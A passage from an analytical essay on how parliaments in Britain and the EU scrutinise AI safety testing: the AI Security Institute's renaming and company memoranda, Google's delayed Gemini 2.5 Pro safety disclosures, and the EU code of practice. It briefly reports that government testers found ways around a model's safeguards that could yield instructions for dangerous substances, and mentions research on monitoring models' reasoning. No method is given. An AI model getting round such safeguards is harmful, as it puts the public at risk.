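After Labour won the election, the new government's reply appeared on 10 January 2025, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025). This was more than seven months after the committee's original report, and the election explains only part of the delay.

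The government did not publish the list of models or name any company. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*, it said that the institute was working with several developers but that many details were commercially sensitive. It also disclosed that work was continuing on agreements with developers for testing before and after release, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. Fourteen months after Bletchley Park, the government was still negotiating at least some of the access that ministers had announced there.

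Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold an unreleased product's test results, but a weaker reason for refusing to say which companies had cooperated, since they had publicly promised to do so.

In its reply, the government did promise to consult shortly on binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful models, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) also reports. Its second promise was to put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it. The government said this would strengthen the institute's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. An Act of that kind could protect the institute from abolition and oblige it to report to Parliament every year, yet leave companies free to turn its testers away, which only the binding requirements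 could have prevented.

On 3 February 2025, a minister repeated the plan for legislation that would place binding requirements on the handful of companies concerned and strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Eleven days later, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

### A new name, announced in Munich

Peter Kyle, who had become technology secretary after the election, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter dated 24 February to Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would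 not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other parts of his department were handling. He had also created a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

The Commons was in recess for most of those ten days, and Kyle made a written statement on the day it returned. But he could have written to Onwurah before he spoke in Munich. The name appears in an agreement with Anthropic that he signed on 13 February, so his department had settled on it by then.

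In his statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the name reflected priorities the team had always had. The institute's founding paper does not support this. Donelan had listed four areas for early testing, and one was the effect of AI on society, including biased outputs and discrimination. Clifford had also told MPs in November 2023 that he regarded unacceptable bias in an AI system as a safety risk. The institute may have done little work on bias in practice, but bias had been part of the plan, so Kyle was narrowing the plan as well as renaming the institute. He kept one of the broader concerns from 2023, that danger could come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them.

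If an Act had set out the institute's purposes, Kyle would probably have had to ask Parliament to amend it, and MPs could have debated whether those purposes should include work on bias. There was no such Act, so he did not need Parliament's consent, and MPs received an explanation after the decision.

Onwurah was already uneasy about the government's direction. Earlier that month Britain had declined to sign the declaration from an international AI summit in Paris, and there was still no AI bill. Wiggin quotes her as saying that together these amounted to an "apparent watering down" of Britain's earlier position.

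### Questions about statutory powers

Members of both Houses kept asking about the law. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025), a junior minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, but she did not mention the institute.

A peer raised the matter again in October, asking whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that the institute was committed to rigorous research into the most serious risks. She repeated the point about existing regulators and added that the government wanted the country prepared for the changes AI would bring.

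Neither minister withdrew or repeated the promise of January 2025. A promise made in a reply to a committee can lapse without an announcement. If the government had dropped a bill already before Parliament, it would have done so on a known date, and members could have demanded reasons. Written questions are poorly suited to preventing such a lapse, because the member cannot follow up on the spot when a minister answers a different question. By April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had described the institute's role in a further written answer as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

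### The memoranda with AI companies

While the bill had still not appeared, DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with three of the companies whose models the institute tests. Safety testing is only one of several subjects in each memorandum.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Kyle signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). It deals first with using Anthropic's models to help people find government information and services online. One paragraph provides for the company and the institute to continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) reported the deal and the institute's change of name together, but as separate decisions.

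OpenAI's memorandum followed in July. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI in government and business, and OpenAI's possible part in building data centres in Britain. On safety, the two sides agreed to work together on understanding and reducing security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, but that wording does not commit OpenAI to handing over a model by a certain date.

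The December agreement with Google DeepMind goes furthest. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to share information on matters such as signs that AI progress is speeding up. The agreement lasts 36 months, whereas the other two have no end date. Google DeepMind also signed a separate research memorandum with the institute. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, say this second memorandum covers joint work on monitoring the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, and on how models affect people's wellbeing and the economy.

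None of DSIT's three memoranda specifies how long before a release the testers get a model or what happens if a company refuses, and none provides for a report to Parliament. Each allows separate binding agreements, so the detailed terms of access may well be in documents that Parliament has not seen.

The memoranda also make the government a prospective customer of companies whose products it tests. In the Google DeepMind agreement, the company is to explore offering a "Gemini for Government" package to departments. A department that hopes to use a company's model in public services has some reason not to publicise the model's flaws. DSIT seems to have seen part of the problem, since the agreement states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competing for contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest over future purchases. Those terms protect rival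 suppliers but do much less to assure the public that the institute would disclose a bad test result.

### Why the treaty procedure does not apply

Parliament has a procedure for examining some agreements that ministers negotiate. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must normally lay a treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the Commons votes against the treaty in that time, the minister can give reasons for going ahead but must then wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can vote against the treaty again in each new period, so in principle MPs can delay ratification indefinitely.

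The memoranda do not meet the Act's definition of a treaty, for two reasons. A treaty must be an agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, and Anthropic is a company. It must also be binding under international law, which the memoranda expressly are not. Even a binding memorandum would fall outside the Act, because the other party would still be a company. A Lords committee noted both exclusions in *Scrutiny of international agreements*, well before any of these deals.

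Peers have argued that ministers should show Parliament important non-binding agreements anyway. For 86 years before the Act, governments followed the Ponsonby rule, a practice of laying treaties before Parliament. In a May 2022 debate, one peer argued that the Act had not replaced this rule for memoranda. The Foreign Office, in a letter quoted in the debate, denied that there had ever been a constitutional convention of routinely publishing non-binding arrangements or submitting them for scrutiny (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The peers were concerned with deals between governments, so winning the argument might not have subjected agreements with companies to the same scrutiny. DSIT voluntarily published its three memoranda with AI companies, but only once they were final.

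### For and against a body without a statute

The best evidence for the voluntary arrangement is how quickly the institute built its capacity. It was testing models within three months of its launch. The AI Security Institute's own account lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Its staff come from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories, and it has early access to leading models and to information about how companies develop them. A regulator still waiting for its founding Act would have had none of this in early 2024.

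However, speed mattered less over time. By June 2026, when peers were still asking for a law, there had been ample time to pass one. The institute's expertise does not depend on the lack of a statute either, because an Act could have left its staff and budget unchanged.

Trust is the more serious consideration, because a company may show unfinished work to researchers who cannot fine it or block a launch, but involve its lawyers when it deals with a regulator. The record gives this some support. Politico's report suggests that early access was poor in the spring of 2024, but it evidently improved, and ministers have since cited pre-launch tests of Anthropic's most powerful models.

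The same tests also support a strong argument for the other side. In *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a Lords exchange of June 2026, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before they went public. The peer said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked for a law giving the institute power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before release. A company may fix a flaw before release or judge it too minor to matter, but Parliament cannot tell which happened unless the institute or the company publishes enough detail.

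Even full access would not settle whether a product is safe. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, points out that the safety institutes mostly test a model's capabilities and not the products that companies build from it. The way a clinic uses a chatbot for patients can cause harm that a test of the underlying model may not reveal.

Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily and can stop doing so, and Britain lost access to a new model in 2026. The institute therefore has a reason to avoid offending the companies it examines. This also affects Parliament, because the facts MPs most want to publish are often those that companies most want to keep private. A law could require companies to submit their models, with the institute remaining a technical adviser and a separate regulator, such as MPs called for in November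 2026, enforcing the duty. Companies might then volunteer less than they do now, knowing where the findings could end up, but the institute would no longer need their permission to start a test.

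## The parliamentarians' complaint about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2024, Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division, was reportedly the only company that had given AISI early access to a model. A year later it released a much stronger model and for months would not say whether AISI had tested it. British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international promise. They pursued the complaint through written questions to a minister and an open letter to the company.

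### What Google promised in Seoul

The promise dates from 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, though some press reports on the dispute put the summit in February. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability". MPs had no vote on them, but a junior minister, Saqib Bhatti, made a statement to the Commons on 23 May, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

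*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived online by AGORA, also includes a promise by the companies to publish a safety framework, a policy for handling severe risks, before the next summit in France in early 2025. Google kept that promise, as Google DeepMind lists a first framework from four days before the Seoul announcement and a second from 4 February 2025.

The dispute was about what Google had to disclose when it released a model. Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks at several stages, including before deployment, and considers outside evaluations "as appropriate". Paragraph VII commits it to telling the public how it is carrying out its promises, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under paragraph VIII, it explains how outsiders such as governments are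 involved, "if at all", in assessing its models. The companies also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. The text sets no deadline for any of these reports.

Sunak's word "accountability" does appear in the text, but paragraph VI, which deals with it, covers only internal arrangements, such as assigning roles and resources. Nobody outside the company has the job of questioning it, so the commitments do not create a forum in Bovens's sense. At the time, Computer Weekly asked DSIT when it would push for mandatory rules, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

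### Five months of waiting

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat its rivals on standard tests. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model was ready for full production. But Google had by then made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, as TIME later pointed out.

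Fortune journalists Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model, for their article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The question was reasonable because Google had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini. A spokesperson said that Google had done its own testing before the release, but did not say whether either government body had evaluated the model.

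Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager" and took it as a sign that Google had not finished its safety tests. Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

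On 28 April Google published a longer model card, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. An updated version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), says that outsiders helped test whether the model could assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but gives only Google's own results. It also reports that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets below the point at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A full technical report followed in June. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the later letter, says in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that this report did not name the testers or say whether any government was among them.

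### Three questions to the minister

On 24 June 2025 an MP asked Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, whether he would hold discussions with Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered on 2 July that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in regular discussions with developers, including Google DeepMind, about their safety frameworks (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She also welcomed Google's latest framework.

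The same day, Kyle received a more pointed question about what assessment he had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark replied on 7 July by repeating her earlier answer word for word, according to Parallel Parliament. An MP had also asked what Kyle was doing to make sure that all the signatories honoured their commitments, and Clark gave the same answer without the parts about Google.

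Clark did not say whether the government thought Google had complied, or whether it had looked into the matter. Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but a year later his department only expected them to keep their word.

The three questions were easier to deflect because none asked whether and when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. That would have been harder to answer in general terms. AISI is part of Kyle's department, so he could easily have found out, though he might still have declined to say, as Donelan had in 2024.

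The minister had to reply to the questions, but they could not compel Google to do anything, and the missing information was about a decision Google had made.

### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI. Its volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians had signed the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) by the time PauseAI UK published it on 29 August. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights.

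The letter accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". It demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which government agencies and independent groups had tested the model, and when.

News reports described the signatories as British lawmakers, which is accurate but overstates Parliament's role in the letter. The list has since grown to 63 names: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They signed as individuals, and the sender's address on the letter is PauseAI UK's.

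A parliamentary proceeding is business that a House or one of its committees conducts under its own rules, such as a debate, a question or an evidence session. No House or committee had agreed to this letter. In 1958 the Commons voted that even an MP's letter to a minister about a nationalised industry was not a proceeding in Parliament, and a campaign group's letter to a company is even further from being one. Hassabis therefore had no duty to reply and could not have been in contempt of Parliament for ignoring the letter. A select committee could have made the same three demands with more force, because his company is based in London, where the committee could have summoned him.

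Even so, more information emerged after the letter than the written questions had produced. PauseAI UK had shown the letter to TIME before publication, and the magazine asked Google for a response. A spokesperson said that Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI and to outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also told the magazine that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Bovens allows that a journalist can be a forum, and here a journalist obtained the answer. The letter seems to have helped by giving TIME a story and Google a reason to respond, since the company had not answered an earlier press enquiry on the same point.

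### Did Google break its word?

Google said it had kept all its public commitments, including those from Seoul. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a company spokesperson said that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", as part of their development, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. A reader would naturally take this to mean that AISI had checked the model before its public release, but Google's own statement to TIME contradicts that.

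The complaint is most convincing under paragraph VIII. Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments were involved in assessing its models. It said nothing about this for five months, even when reporters asked. Google could point out that the paragraph sets no deadline and does not require a company to name its testers or give a separate explanation for each model. But the phrase "third party external testers" does not show whether a government took part. Google also could not easily plead commercial secrecy, because the exception for sensitive information is in paragraph VII and covers only the promises in paragraphs I to VI. The words "if at all" also mean that Google could have complied by saying that no government had tested the model yet.

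Paragraph I is a weaker basis for the complaint, and PauseAI says only that Google violated the paragraph's spirit. It requires a company to assess risks before deployment but lets the company decide when outside evaluations are appropriate. It mentions evaluations by a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. The British government's announcement lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", so one could argue that Britain counts too, though the words "as appropriate" would still apply. Giving AISI the model late is harder to reconcile with the separate promise of pre-deployment testing from the Bletchley Park summit, which the letter does not mention.

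It is harder to judge whether Google's own testing satisfied paragraph I. In April the spokesperson said Google had carried out "development" and "assurance" evaluations before the release. The model card describes both, but it treats the tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, as separate. Google wrote that its results on those tests for the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that the new one was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google may well have run the full set on Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March too, but its public statements did not establish that.

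The late model card probably did not break the letter of the commitments, which do not specify timing. Google's defence that the release was experimental is less persuasive. The commitments do not define deployment, but a risk assessment before deployment is meant to happen before people can be harmed, and calling a release experimental does little to protect them. A pledge Google made at the White House in July 2023 was more specific. It called for reports, including the safety evaluations carried out, on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Critics in the press cited that pledge, but the parliamentarians' letter relied only on the Seoul commitments.

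No body was responsible for deciding between these readings. The signatories did not invoke consumer protection law, which sometimes allows regulators to treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

### Google's later reports

Google disclosed more about its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025 it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* alongside the model card. According to the report, Google tests for dangerous capabilities before the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, which is close to the definition the letter had asked for. Independent groups examined an earlier version of the model with their own methods, and Google considered their findings when it decided that the model had not reached a dangerous level.

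The report summarises what these groups found on weapons but does not name the groups. The omission drew a complaint on thezvi, a newsletter about AI. A month later, Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3. They also wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI since 2023 to test its "most capable models", but did not say whether these included Gemini 3.

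The parliamentarians may have contributed to these changes, but Google had other reasons to make them. Journalists and experts had been criticising its reporting since April. The November report also refers to "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, which had begun to impose duties on developers of models that pose such risk in August.

By the time of Gemini 4 Argon, in autumn 2026, Google was publishing far more. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, puts the safety report at 217 pages and the model card at 14. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate entries for independent testing on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave the model to selected cybersecurity partners, on 30 September, and said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access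 before a wider release.

In October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed that AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. MPs had failed to get this kind of answer about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Narayan had a reason to volunteer it, because reports the month before had said that Washington was asking American companies to keep new models from British testers.

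## The European Parliament and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

Google's Seoul promises were not backed by law, whereas the European Union has the AI Act of 2024, which both the European Parliament and the Council approved. The Act describes the duties for the most capable models in a few general sentences, and most of the detail on how to test a model and manage its risks is in a code of practice. Outside experts wrote the code, companies can choose whether to sign it, and Parliament had no power to amend or reject it.

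### How the Act leads to a code

The Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) in the EU. Article 53 requires them to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. They must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The article does not specify which tests they must run or how much risk is acceptable.

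Under Article 56, codes of practice supply this detail until formal technical standards exist. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organises the drafting. Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed codes in its own version of the Act. The codes entered the text during closed negotiations in late 2023, apparently after France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation".

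No company has to sign the code, but one that does not sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying with the AI Act and can expect more requests for information. For companies that do sign, the Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Regulators will therefore probably give less attention to a risk that the code leaves out, even if the Act covers it.

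### Who wrote it and who signed it

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), they had input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others. The experts were unpaid. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and most worked at institutions outside the EU. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

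Model providers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants met them only in large online meetings where few people got to speak. The Act gives providers a bigger role, and they know their own models best, but they were also the companies the code was supposed to restrain.

The experts delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. It has 40 measures in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that follow it write a framework for managing severe risks and send the AI Office a report on each model.

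The AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, judged the code adequate on 1 August. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect the next day. By then 26 companies had signed, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which still has to obey the Act, refused to sign, saying that the code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

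### What Parliament can do about each kind of act

Parliament's control is strongest over delegated acts. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can use a delegated act to change the computing threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, which the Act set at 10^25 operations. Parliament then has three months, which it can extend by another three, to block the change. It can also revoke the Commission's power to make delegated acts under the Act.

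The Commission can use an implementing act to approve a code and give it "general validity", which would probably make the code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had not signed it. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have set common rules through an implementing act. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that a committee of national experts can reject a draft implementing act by qualified majority. Parliament can give only a non-binding opinion on whether the Commission has exceeded its powers, so members have no formal ground for objecting that a code is too weak.

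For guidelines, and for a code that the Commission has not approved by implementing act, members have only questions, hearings and letters.

How the code would take legal effect therefore mattered. Article 56 provides for an assessment by the AI Office and the Board, and separately for approval by implementing act. The Act lets companies rely on an "approved" code but does not make clear which procedure counts as approval. In a published FAQ, the Commission seemed to treat the implementing act as approval. Then, eight days after the code came out, it stated in guidelines that a positive assessment was enough.

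This reading is defensible, since EU data protection law treats codes of conduct in a similar way. But it allowed the code to take effect without an implementing act, so Parliament had no occasion to give even a non-binding opinion. And because the Commission made this decision in guidelines, Parliament could not block it either.

### The working group

Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties formed a joint working group in autumn 2024 to monitor how the Commission carried out the Act. Kroet (2024) reported that its co-chairs would be Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who had led Parliament's work on the Act, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Members asked early on for a list of participants in the drafting and for a chance to share their own views with the experts. Benifei told MLex, a news service on regulation, that missteps at this stage could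 be "disastrous".

Although Article 56 does not mention Parliament, the AI Office consulted the working group on each of the three drafts. The co-chairs then reported to their committees about once a month in the first half of 2025, and the European Parliament put recordings online. In December 2024 Benifei said that some measures in the first draft needed to be clearer and stronger, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reports that in February he still had "serious concerns", particularly about how much companies would disclose about their training data.

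The working group could comment on the code while it was still being drafted, whereas British MPs saw the AI Security Institute's agreements only after ministers had signed them, if at all. Bovens would call the working group's role consultation rather than accountability, because the experts drafting the code did not have to explain themselves to the group's members or accept their comments.

### The negotiators' letter

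The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, set out two lists of risks. Companies would always have to assess the risks on the first list, which covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The second, optional list contained further risks for them to consider, including threats to fundamental rights and democracy. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that discrimination and loss of privacy were now on the optional list, although the Act gives both as examples of systemic risk.

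Two weeks later, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. Five, including Benifei, were sitting members of Parliament, two were former members, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council as a Spanish minister. According to Fortune (2025), they called reinterpreting the Act through a code "dangerous, undemocratic" and feared that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration.

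They also made a legal argument, that the drafters had confused which providers face the strictest duties with which risks those providers must assess. A model's capabilities help to decide whether the duties apply, they argued, but a provider under those duties must assess every systemic risk its model may pose, including risks to rights and democracy. Their examples were a provider that adopts more extreme political positions and one that facilitates foreign interference or election manipulation. They cited a 2012 case that Parliament won against the Council, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if it did not reflect the Act.

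The Act's wording gave the drafters some support, since it defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A recruitment tool can discriminate against women even if it runs on a fairly weak model, so that harm does not obviously qualify. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters also reasoned that a developer cannot know all the ways other companies will use its model, and that the companies that build products on it should be responsible for those uses.

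The same definition, however, also includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The drafters could fairly say that many rights violations are not systemic risks, but a company can hardly know whether its model poses such a risk unless it assesses the model, and the third draft did not require it to. The negotiators had a strong argument on that point, although their memories of closed talks would be weak evidence in court.

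Other critics thought the draft too strict. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional law, argued that parts of it went beyond the Act and that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving the draft unchanged. Industry groups made a similar complaint. Critics on both sides were therefore telling the Commission that the code departed from the law, and no court had ruled on who was right.

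The letter had no more formal force than the one British parliamentarians later sent to Demis Hassabis. But Virkkunen, unlike Hassabis, has to answer the European Parliament's questions as part of her job.

### What changed in the final text

The final code has only one compulsory list of named risks, which contains the same four as before and does not include threats to fundamental rights. But each company must now also follow a process to identify any other systemic risks its model poses, and in doing so must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company still decides whether the risks it finds are systemic.

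This gave the negotiators part of what they wanted. Benifei told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The letter plausibly helped, because its signatories included the people who had led the drafting of the law that the code was meant to put into practice. But campaign groups had raised the same objection, and each of the experts signed a declaration that forbids them from discussing how they reached their decisions before July 2030 without the AI Office's written permission.

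Other parts of the text became weaker. On 9 July, the day before the code was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that members from several parties had sent the Commission written questions about "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency, and about weaker rules on risk assessment. They also asked why most providers had reportedly received the full final draft when nobody had consulted Parliament on such large changes.

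Under the published code's public transparency measure, a company publishes summaries of its safety framework and model reports only where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. The full versions go to the AI Office, so members of Parliament will often know little more than the public about what a company found.

The questions came too late to affect the code or the AI Office's assessment of it. The Commission had six weeks to answer, until about 20 August. By then the code had been out for more than a month and the AI Office had judged it adequate.

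Benifei and McNamara were among the members who complained. Yet on 16 July, as co-chairs of the working group, they called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they also urged all providers to sign it in full. The two positions can be reconciled, because members could not improve the text once it was final, and attacking it might have given companies an excuse not to sign.

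### A complaint to the Ombudswoman

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who had signed the letter to Virkkunen, continued to press the Commission on a narrower point, the energy companies use to develop a model. The Act requires them to keep up-to-date information on this, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. He asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could not amend the code, only decide whether it was adequate as a whole.

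In October 2025 he took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. She asked the Commission why it could not assess individual parts of the code, and how it would decide whether to approve the code by implementing act, as Lagodinsky had suggested (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

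Lagodinsky, who had helped to negotiate the Act, sought an independent review of how the Commission was applying it by complaining to the Ombudsman, as any EU citizen or resident can. The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding.

The Commission's answer to him is unsatisfactory. The experts had finished their work, so if the Commission cannot correct a clause, probably no one can before the next review. The Commission could at least have refused to call the code adequate until the experts fixed the clause.

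### Amendments and enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. This time Parliament had its full legislative powers. McNamara became one of the two members leading the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026), and remained co-chair of the working group. In February 2026 Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, presented the proposal to the group and took questions.

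Parliament approved the final text in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July. It delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, and for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. It also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, a ban the Commission had not proposed. Legislators could add provisions to the bill, which they could not do with the code.

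The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to correct problems and impose fines. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025. In its announcement, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, which is close to what the negotiators requested in their letter.

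Under the amendments, the AI Office also supervises many AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. National authorities supervise most of the rest. More of the important decisions therefore fall to a body that the European Parliament, but not national parliaments, can question directly.

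Parliament cannot order the AI Office to open a case, nor can it overturn a decision to close one. Companies can challenge fines in the Court of Justice, but members who think the AI Office is too lenient will mostly have to rely on questions, hearings and their influence over its budget.

### Does a code adapt faster than a law?

The main argument for leaving so much to a code is that AI changes faster than legislators can act. Braun and Harasimiuk, who write on non-binding rules in EU law, call this the "pacing problem" and explain that the Commission wants flexible regulation that draws on companies' technical knowledge. If the Act listed specific tests, some would soon be out of date, and the Commission would need a new law to replace them.

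The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, but Parliament and the Council agreed the 2026 amendments in less than eight months. The experts took a little over nine months to write the code. The comparison is inexact, because delaying a deadline is easier than writing 40 technical measures, but it suggests that EU legislators can move quickly when they want to.

The plan is to review the code at least every two years. In the meantime, the Commission has been explaining the existing text. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk, with a detailed checklist for one of the code's measures. Parliament voted on the AI Act, but not on the code that interprets it or the report that interprets the code.

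The argument from speed is strongest for technical matters, such as how to run a particular test. It is much weaker for the question that divided the negotiators and the drafters, which was whether a company must look for risks to fundamental rights at all. That is a political choice and does not need frequent updating. The legislators could have used an annex to the Act to list the risks that companies must look for, and let the Commission update the list by delegated act. The Commission could then have added new risks within months, and Parliament could have blocked any removals.

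## The US government's 2026 orders against Anthropic

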